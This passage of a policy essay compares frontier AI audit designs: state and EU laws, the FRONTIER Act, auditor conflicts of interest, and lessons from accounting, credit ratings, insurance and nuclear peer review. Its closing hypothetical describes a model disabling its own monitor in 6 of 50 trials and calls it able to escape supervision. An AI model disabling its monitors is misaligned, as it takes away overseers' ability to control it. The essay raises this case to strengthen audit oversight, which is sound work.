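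The idea that company-controlled oversight protects chief executives is still largely conjecture. Nobody has established that OpenAI's directors would have overruled its executives if they had known about the reported warnings over testing. Sam Altman kept his job in 2023 because staff supported him, and no audit was involved.

There is even less evidence about market position. Nobody appears to have measured whether businesses choose a model because its developer has a clean report, or whether audit rules have kept a competitor out of the market. Researchers may be able to test the first after 2028, when developers begin publishing summaries of their Illinois audits and customers can react to a bad one.

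## What laws and standards require of AI auditors

Illinois passed its audit requirement by 52 votes to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York dropped their audit requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* both treat the audit as Illinois's addition to rules the three states share.

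California regulates auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Two laws became official on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state to designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a compulsory register for anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law. In the EU, the Code of Practice calls for signatories to use outside evaluators, and the European Commission can also evaluate models itself.

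The federal FRONTIER Act would go further than any of these. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action beyond its referral to two committees. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

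The table leaves out New York, which has no audit rules to compare. A dash marks a point that the law or the published summaries of it do not specify.

| | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to use an outsider | None | Annual audit from 2028 | Signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Annual audit for large developers; licensed verifier as well for very large ones |
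| Who chooses | Developer | Developer | Developer; the Commission for its own evaluations | Developer, from a list of licensees for the verifier |
| Who pays | Developer may pay; a designated verifier's fee can't depend on the result | – | – | Developer may pay; the annual audit fee can't depend on the result |
| Barred ties | Interests likely to impair independence, auditing one's own work, job-seeking during the audit | Financial interest in the developer | Financial, operational or management dependence | Financial interest either way; verifiers must be independent of the AI industry |
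| What the outsider checks | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks | A model's systemic risks | Audit: compliance with the framework. Verifier: whether safeguards are adequate |
| Access | None guaranteed, but the auditor must report gaps | Required, details – | Adequate access for evaluators; the Commission can demand source code | All information reasonably necessary |
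| Publication | Report goes to the developer, with no duty to publish | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summaries of the developer's own reports, where necessary | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| Who can discipline the outsider | State agency; the accountancy board for accountants | – | – | Commerce Department, for licensed verifiers |
| Legal protection | None, but a court may consider an audit | – | None automatic | Near-total immunity for verifiers, none for developers in the audit provisions |

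All of the laws in the table let the developer choose its own auditor or evaluator, which is the form of control that most worries critics of company-run audits. The laws differ much more in what they allow the auditor to do.

### Which ties disqualify an auditor

From 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Under the law's text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor can't take a job if it has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It can't evaluate its own work or assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit. A reasonable fee doesn't count as a disqualifying interest.

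These rules would probably stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic while promoting Anthropic's products, and Goodfire from auditing an OpenAI model whose behaviour it had helped to correct. But they apply only to covered audits, which assess controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law". California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a check on whether Anthropic had followed its framework would be covered. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research probably wouldn't be covered. A developer with a conflicted evaluator could avoid the rules by describing the work as a model evaluation rather than a compliance audit.

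California's legislature also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with developers. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a developer within 12 months of auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there while the audit is under way, so they can apply as soon as it ends. A one-year ban would have been hard on auditors because the field is small and developers are the main alternative employers. For the same reason, the hope of a job offer could influence an auditor long before they apply.

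Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of AB 1405's independence rules. If one of them breaks the law, the state's accountancy board investigates rather than the agency. This is reasonable because accountants' independence rules are older and more detailed than any written for AI, but it means that auditors doing the same work have different rules and regulators.

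Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use a shorter test, which bars a "financial interest". The phrase plainly covers shares, but it can't cover every payment, because the FRONTIER Act expressly lets the developer pay its auditor. It is much less clear whether it covers a consulting contract or a deal to resell the developer's software, the kinds of ties a large professional firm is most likely to have.

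SB 813 may allow verifiers to depend financially on the AI companies they assess. Under the enacted text, the agency must consider whether a verifier has any "operational or management dependence" on those companies, but California only asks verifiers to make sure that financial relationships don't affect their judgement. A firm that earned 90% of its income from one developer might still qualify. The EU Code's definition of an independent evaluator uses similar words but also rules out financial dependence. The agency could write a stricter rule, but it must first consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology, but their employers would be the verifiers' customers.

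### Following a framework or being safe

DLA Piper (2026) quotes the Illinois law as requiring an audit "of compliance" with the law's section on safety frameworks, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit the same way. Crowell & Moring describe it as examining "model risks and mitigations", which sounds broader, but the narrower reading follows the statute's words. Under that reading, an auditor could report that a developer's framework left out a required part, such as cybersecurity or the risks of using models internally. If the framework included every required part but set a very high threshold for danger, the developer could pass the audit with a dangerous model.

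Cooley (2026) welcomes the Illinois law as a move towards making companies show that their processes are "actually operating as intended". The White House Accord sets almost the same test, with the same weakness, but the Illinois audit is more useful because the law specifies what a framework must cover and enforces the duty with fines.

The FRONTIER Act would keep this kind of audit for "large" developers and add a tougher assessment for "very large" ones. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one that has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the bill covered "only the handful of companies" building the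 most powerful models. Counting spending would bring in a well-funded newcomer with little revenue. Illinois would miss such a company because its audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The bill would require very large developers to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models they use only internally. Safeguards count as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each.

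Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish those two probabilities, so the verdict would depend mostly on the verifier's judgement. Whether the benefits exceed the expected loss is the right question to ask about a dangerous model, but a conflict of interest can influence the answer far more than it can influence the result of a compliance audit.

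### Who sees the report

In California, a registered auditor gives its report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must describe what the auditor couldn't assess and any material gaps in its access, which will help a board judge how far to trust a clean report. The public will be able to look up the auditor's qualifications and procedures on the register, but not its findings. Designated verifiers must report to the state each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, though not on the results of their audits.

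Illinois requires more openness. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the law requires a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, with copies to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the annual audit report would go to the developer, which would redact it before sending it to the Commerce Department. Another clause would require developers to send the department an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. The two clauses are hard to reconcile. An official who sees only the redacted report can't tell whether the redactions were justified.

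A licensed verifier would send its report to the department and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. Officials could request the unredacted report, and federal or state attorneys general could ask the department to review any redaction they thought too broad. The department would have 30 days to decide. Under a rule like this, an official could have checked Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report, so readers would not have had to trust the company's reasons for them.

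The bill would guarantee both annual auditors and verifiers timely access to records, staff and systems. It would let developers restrict what annual auditors copy or write down and require them to work on the premises. These restrictions are a sensible response to the worry about leaks, provided they don't make it impossible to analyse records as lengthy as those in the Hugging Face case.

A developer could still escape a bad audit by replacing the auditor before it finishes, because the duty to publish an annual audit begins when the developer receives the report. Suppose an auditor shows managers a draft finding that the company skipped a required test. The company ends the contract and hires another firm, which misses the problem and delivers a clean report before the deadline. The bill's audit provisions would not require the company to tell anyone about the first auditor. American listed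 companies, by contrast, must publicly report a change of accountant within four business days and describe certain disagreements with the old one. Lawmakers could fairly easily adopt the same rule for AI auditors.

### Discipline and lawsuits

If an auditor breaks AB 1405, the California agency can remove it from the register, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem, and refer it to the attorney general. Removal would end the auditor's business in covered audits, so it is a serious threat if the agency has the staff to investigate. Auditors' employees can report misconduct, and the law protects them from retaliation. In Illinois, the official summary of the law mentions penalties for violations but no licence or register for auditors, so a careless auditor may have little to lose except its reputation.

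Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer had failed to make them. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report bad news. It may even lead them to report too much, because an unnecessary warning would do them little harm compared with losing a licence over a missed danger.

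The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over a death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, because few evaluators would take the work if one missed flaw could expose them to claims for billions of dollars. But defenders of company-chosen auditors cite the threat of being sued as a reason to trust them, and the bill would remove most of that threat, so trust in verifiers would have to rest mainly on the licence.

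An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The final version only lets courts take an audit into account when deciding a developer's liability. This is much weaker than a safe harbour, but it may still favour developers. No one has to commission an audit or publish the result, so a developer can present a clean report in court, while a victim must first find out that a bad one exists.

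### The European rules

The EU Code asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks before release. A signatory can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The exception for failed searches is understandable because the field is so small, but it gives a developer that doesn't want an evaluator a reason to search half-heartedly. A developer that uses this exception must still account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

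After release, signatories to the Code are supposed to give outside evaluators free access to suitable versions of the model and not to retaliate legally against those who follow the agreed terms. Following the Code helps a developer show that it has met its duties under the AI Act, but doesn't create a legal presumption that it has.

The Commission's own powers are stronger. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or when a developer's documents aren't enough to establish compliance. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the EU appointed 60 such experts in June. A developer that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to report a serious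 incident.

This is the only enacted arrangement in the table in which the evaluator needs neither the developer's invitation nor its money. The Commission has been able to enforce it only since August 2026, and 60 experts, most of whom presumably have other jobs, can't watch every frontier model continuously. But the possibility of a Commission evaluation could work like the backchecks in Gujarat, by giving developers and their chosen evaluators reason to think somebody may repeat the test.

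### AEF-1

Evaluators have written their own rules while they wait for governments to act. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, publishes a voluntary standard called AEF-1. It relies on evaluators disclosing their working conditions and conflicts of interest, which readers can compare with the standard's minimum conditions.

The standard's disclosures let a reader see that SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model was far shorter than recommended. But the standard didn't entitle SecureBio to more time, and nobody can punish an evaluator that ignores it or a developer that refuses its terms. Legislators could strengthen it by requiring the same disclosures in every audit report, including the fee, the length of access and the company's rights over the text.

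### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, and must post a summary online. The employer chooses the auditor. It also decides whether the law applies to its software, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions.

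For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 posted audits and 13 notices telling candidates about automated hiring tools. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such tools, and others may have decided that a human made the real decision. Outsiders couldn't tell which, so an employer that hid a bad audit looked the same as one that had nothing to audit. Silent exits create the same problem in AI evaluations.

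City officials didn't find the missing audits either. A New York State Comptroller review published in December 2025 found that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The agency had found one apparent violation among the 32 companies it looked at, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

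Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem by using revenue or spending to decide who needs an audit, which is harder to dispute than whether software "substantially" assists a decision. The FRONTIER Act would also require a public list of large developers, so anyone could see which ones were missing a report. Any audit law could easily add such a list.

### Audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter rules on auditors. Under Article 37, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have provided related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must cooperate, publish the report and explain what it will do about the recommendations.

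The platforms published their first audits in late 2024. The rules against ties between auditors and platforms were much tighter than those in Illinois, but the platforms still chose and paid their auditors. Under the Commission's rules for these audits, a negative conclusion on a single duty makes the whole opinion negative. Readers therefore have to study the individual findings to tell a platform with one minor failing from one that ignores most of the law.

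The first fine under the Act came from the Commission's own investigation. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened the investigation two years earlier and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, before X's first audit came out. One case doesn't establish that the audits were useless, since they may have led platforms to fix problems quietly, but it suggests that a government that requires audits should keep its own power to investigate.

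### The Facebook assessments

Facebook's privacy assessments show that auditors can miss problems. A 2012 settlement order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the company to get an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook selected and hired the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval.

In its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough to provide reasonable assurance. Ten months into that period, Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. PwC's report did not indicate any of this, and the public learned the scale from the press in 2018.

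Having a government agency approve the assessor evidently wasn't enough. PwC was assessing a privacy programme that Facebook had designed, and such assessments can rest heavily on what managers tell the assessor. When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it required the assessor to gather and test evidence itself rather than rely primarily on management's statements. The new rules also forbade Facebook to mislead the assessor and let the FTC remove it.

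The FRONTIER Act's audit provisions adopt only part of this. They guarantee access to evidence and would let the Commerce Department revoke a verifier's licence. They penalise false statements in some of the reports a developer publishes or sends to officials, but not lies told to the auditor.

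## Ways to take the choice of auditor away from the company

Facebook chose its own privacy assessor, and most AI audit laws also leave the choice to the developer. Some reformers would give the choice to a common fund, a government or the industry as a group. Others would still let developers choose, but only among licensed verifiers, or among insurers with their own money at risk. None of these designs removes all six controls a company can have over an evaluator, and each gives someone new an opportunity to interfere.

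### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they put that at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, about as much as a large listed company pays its financial auditor.

The Frontier Model Forum would start a fund, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set rules for who qualifies as an assessor and which methods are acceptable. It would assign an assessor to each developer and replace that assessor after a fixed period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

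Under this design, the developer would no longer choose the auditor or control its payment, and would lose much of its control over whether the engagement continues. It would still control the auditor's access and, unless the fund's rules or a law said otherwise, publication.

The fund could also come under the same pressure that assessors face now. Suppose five developers each pay in $30 million a year, and one threatens to leave after a harsh report. The fund would lose a fifth of its income if that company left, so its managers would have a reason to assign it a more lenient assessor next time. A mandatory levy would remove the threat. Legislators would have to define the levy carefully, since one based on capital spending might raise little from a developer that rents its computers from a cloud provider.

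In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, while Koivula and Tlaie would have the fund select them. The fund could match a biology specialist to a biological risk, but companies could lobby whoever makes the selection. The fund could keep most of the benefit of matching and still limit lobbying by choosing at random among the assessors qualified for each type of risk, if there were at least a few of them.

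### Licensed verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have developed the idea of regulatory markets. A government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, and each company must buy oversight from one of them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) explains that these regulators would compete for clients but not on how well they meet public goals, because the government would set the same goals for all of them. A regulator that failed to meet them could lose its licence.

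Fathom promotes a similar system, in which independent verification organisations certify developers. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that lets a state department approve up to five such organisations in a pilot. Certification there would help a company in court but would not fully shield it from liability.

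Licensing prevents a developer from hiring an unqualified verifier, and the government's goals limit how far the developer and verifier can narrow the scope of the work. But the developer still chooses and pays the verifier, so the arrangement works only if officials notice when a verifier has become lenient. Officials can't rely on catastrophes to reveal leniency, because catastrophes are too rare.

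Suppose two verifiers have each certified five models. Each model certified by the careful verifier has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while each model certified by the careless one has a 2% chance. The careless verifier has about a 74% chance of getting through three years without a catastrophe, compared with about 93% for the careful one. Officials would therefore learn very little from a clean three-year record about which kind of verifier they had licensed. To find out, they would have to inspect the verifier's work.

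Hadfield and Clark's later article, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), accepts that such markets won't work in all circumstances. Frontier AI may be one of the harder cases, because the worst outcomes are rare and irreversible.

### Will verifiers repeat the credit-rating failure?

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares competing verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If an agency doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. Government certification of the agencies didn't prevent this, because any penalty would come years later and would never be large enough to threaten an agency's survival, while an agency that refused would have lost business immediately.

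Scholl expects AI verifiers to meet the government's minimum standard and otherwise compete on speed and cost. Customers won't necessarily demand stricter checks. The buyer of a building wants strict fire inspections, but the buyer of an AI model may prefer more features and less checking, since other people would bear much of the harm from a disaster.

Supporters of private verifiers reply that governments lack the skill and speed to do the job themselves, because officials understand frontier models less well than developers do and detailed rules go out of date as the technology changes. The Institute for Law and AI describes this reasoning fairly, although it opposes letting developers pick their verifiers. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a study of auditing in nine industries by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, also treats the choice as a trade-off, in which public auditors are usually more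 independent and private ones usually more flexible.

The argument about skill is a good reason to use private testers, but it doesn't justify letting the developer choose one. An official could assign testers at random without understanding neural networks. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate. He is right about a simple lottery, in which a verifier would get the same amount of work whether or not its methods improved.

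A weighted lottery could preserve some competition. Officials might plant ten flaws in a test model, and a verifier that found eight would be twice as likely to win each assignment as one that found four. Verifiers would then compete to find problems rather than to please clients. The main weakness is that verifiers might get better at finding planted flaws but not real ones.

In 2010 the US Senate approved a similar scheme, Senator Al Franken's proposal for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex securities. The final law replaced it with a study, and regulators never adopted the proposal, so we don't know whether assigning agencies would have fixed credit ratings.

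Developers may find it harder to shop for a lenient verifier than banks did, because AI evaluators are few and many are nonprofits that could turn the work down. But a verification market is meant to attract more firms, which would make shopping easier. AI is also harder to check than loans. One reader of Scholl's essay pointed out that the rating agencies could at least examine all the loans, whereas verifiers can't interpret most of what happens inside a model.

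The two sides are closer than they appear. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the nonprofit Fathom, argues that verification should be compulsory where the risks are catastrophic, and concedes that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary certification. Scholl's objection is strongest for catastrophic risks, so a single government-assigned verifier might satisfy much of it.

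### Mandatory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that wrongly judged a developer to be safe would have to pay for the mistake, whereas a verifier might lose only its licence. The developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but leniency would cost the insurer money. Brundage and other researchers also think insurers would be a good choice to employ auditors, because insurers profit from measuring risk accurately.

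An insurer has a financial incentive to prevent losses only up to the limit of its policy. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, and a thorough inspection would reduce the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The inspection would save the insurer an average of $5 million a year, so it would sensibly pay no more than that. If the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, the same inspection would be worth $500 million a year to society. An insurer would therefore buy far too little inspection for the largest risks.

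CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers can't currently see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and it never developed a system for verifying customers' security. A law could give AI insurers the right to inspect developers' systems, but insurers would still have to estimate the chance of events that have never happened, and some might refuse to sell a policy.

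If every insurer refused to cover frontier AI developers, those developers couldn't legally operate. Legislators would then have to either let insurers stop frontier AI development or lower the amount of cover the law requires. They would probably come under heavy pressure to lower it.

### Public inspectors and their access

Governments could also do the testing themselves. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require deep access to a model, and leave most audits of governance and security to private firms under public supervision. They estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff for this.

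Britain's AI Security Institute is good evidence that a government can hire the necessary experts. In January 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. But later events showed how easily a skilled inspector can lose its access.

Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to selected partners on 1 September without first giving it to the institute to test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. This at first looked like one company's decision, because the institute had just tested OpenAI's Astra.

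Then on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. That concern is reasonable for a model that is very good at hacking, but the request let the US government decide when the UK government could inspect it.

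The United States reversed its position in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute would again test models before release. He admitted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A British law requiring developers to submit their models would have stopped Anthropic from choosing to decline, but it might not have helped against an American order to withhold them. In June, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the EU access to an earlier Mythos model, but US export controls ended that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Commission has had stronger powers over developers since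 August, but a company might one day face a European demand for a model that American law forbids it to share.

An inspector's own government can also weaken it. The US testing centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to the White House, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The centre has had no permanent head since its last director resigned, and its budget of $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's. Closer ties to the president might bring it more money and influence, but they would also make it easier for politicians to soften or suppress a finding that embarrassed an American company.

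### The nuclear industry's peer reviews

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, regularly spend a couple of weeks at each plant and grade it. INPO gives the grades to the utilities' chief executives in private. A bad grade is embarrassing, and it also costs the utility money because the industry's own insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

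The utilities accepted these inspections because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and regulators against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. No single utility controls who inspects its plant or what the inspectors examine, but the industry as a whole controls the entire process, including what the public learns.

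Peer pressure alone was sometimes too weak. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough improvement. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board, and the company's top executives left. The episode suggests that a peer body can be very effective once a regulator has shown it will act.

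INPO's secrecy has probably made utilities more candid with it, but it has also kept information from outsiders. A campaign group sued for reports on plant incidents that INPO had voluntarily given the regulator, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them.

The Frontier Model Forum would be the obvious host for an AI version. As with the utilities, one frontier developer's failures can affect the others to some extent, and OpenAI's incidents in 2026 led to demands for controls on all of them. But most utilities at the time had regional monopolies and could show each other their methods without losing customers. AI developers compete directly and guard their training methods closely. There are also so few of them that a reviewer would soon be reviewed by the company it had just criticised. And no American regulator can shut down a frontier developer as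 the commission shut down Peach Bottom.

### What changed after Enron

Accountants once relied on peer review too. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen's work and gave it a clean report months before Andersen was convicted over Enron. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which replaced peer review for firms that audit listed companies.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left the choice of auditor with the company but moved it from managers to a committee of independent directors, who must hire, pay and supervise the auditor. Audit firms may no longer sell the companies they audit certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. The partners who lead a company's audit must hand over to someone else after five years, although the firm can stay indefinitely. If a company's new chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit, the audit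 firm generally has to wait a year before auditing that company again.

Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards, inspects audits and can punish auditors. It gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so no auditor can cut its funding. It inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

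PCAOB inspectors have kept finding serious problems. They record a "Part I.A deficiency" when a firm signed an audit opinion without enough evidence to support it. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* reports such deficiencies in 12% of the inspected audits by the four biggest firms in 2020, 16% in 2021, and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. For all inspected firms, the PCAOB reported 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors also choose audits partly for their risk, so the rate for all audits may be lower.

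The four biggest firms' rate then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 (Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, 2026). *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that random variation had a 1 in 14,000 chance of producing the latest fall, and concludes that the audits, the inspection methods or the regulator's attitude must have changed.

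The regulator had changed. Canadian Accountant reports that the board survived an attempt to abolish it, lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff, and that its chair left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the official who oversees the board. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the 2025 results came from a mostly reconstituted board and inspection programme. Better audits may still explain the fall, since inspectors were finding deficiency rates of about a third at two medium-sized firms. But outsiders can't easily tell whether audits have improved or scrutiny has weakened, and they would have the same difficulty with an overseer of AI auditors.

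The board also keeps some criticism secret. A firm has 12 months to fix weaknesses in its quality controls, and the board publishes them only if the firm fails to do so, as in a case that the PCAOB (2026) announced in March. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but their clients may rely on a weak firm for a year without knowing it.

Inspectors can also have conflicts of interest. The audit firm KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for this. An AI overseer would recruit from a smaller field, so it would need strict rules about where its inspectors may work next.

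### Assurance levels and limits on auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a similar overseer for AI auditors. The overseer would accredit auditors, inspect their work, for example by having another auditor repeat it, and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. To make capture harder, its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members. Sharing that power might make it harder for the US government alone to weaken the overseer, although governments that disagree could also paralyse it.

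They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an audit can establish:

| Level | Basis for the conclusion | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests of particular systems over weeks or a few months, with much reliance on information from the company | Problems elsewhere in the company, and false information from it | $300,000–$600,000 |
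| AAL-2 | Direct evidence that auditors gather over months | Problems outside the areas sampled, and sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Continuous access to nearly all relevant activity over several years | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Checks designed to withstand determined cheating, as in arms control | New methods of evasion and compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

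Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. The levels would stop a company from presenting a quick test as a full investigation, but a developer that chose its own auditor could still look for a lenient one at the level it needed.

Their rules on conflicts of interest take into account how few experts there are. A lead auditor couldn't directly own shares in the company under audit, while other members of the team would only have to disclose theirs. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before working on the other side. If a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit.

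The paper also recommends that auditors avoid depending on one client. Other professions often limit the income from any one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's total. An AI auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there are barely that many frontier developers. The paper therefore suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take other work.

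Brundage and colleagues think allowing companies to choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They list insurers, government-run pools, industry levies and business customers as possible sources of audit funding, but don't recommend one because there is too little evidence. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

Some of the paper's supporters have an interest in more auditing. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits but doesn't conduct them. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) lists Fathom and an AI insurance company among AVERI's funders. These interests are a reason to scrutinize the paper's claims about demand for audits, but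 its limits on shareholding and revenue would not enrich auditors.

### One bad finding under each design

Suppose an evaluator finds, two weeks before a launch, that a new model disabled its own monitor in 6 of 50 trials. The developer thinks it can fix the problem but doesn't want customers to hear about it. The table shows who could keep the finding from the public under each design.

| Design | Who learns of it first | Who could stop it from reaching the public |
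|---|---|---|
| Common fund | The assessor, then the developer and the fund | The developer, if it still controls publication; the fund's managers, if they fear losing contributions |
| Licensed verifier | The verifier, then the developer and perhaps a government agency | The verifier, by softening the finding to keep a client; the developer, by replacing the verifier; the agency, by keeping the report confidential |
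| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, then the developer | The insurer and the developer, by agreeing on a higher premium |
| Public inspector | The inspector and its government | That government; or the developer or another government, by withholding the model beforehand |
| Peer body | The reviewers, then the developer's chief executive | The member companies together |
| Brundage and colleagues' audit | The auditor, then the board, executives and perhaps a regulator | The company, by leaving it out of the public summary, though the auditor could refuse to vouch for the summary |

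Some of these designs could protect the public without informing it. An insurer might triple the developer's premium until it repaired the monitor, and a peer body might shame the developer's chief executive into delaying the launch. Customers would be safer in both cases, but they wouldn't know that the developer had nearly released a model that could escape supervision, and legislators would have one less reason to act.

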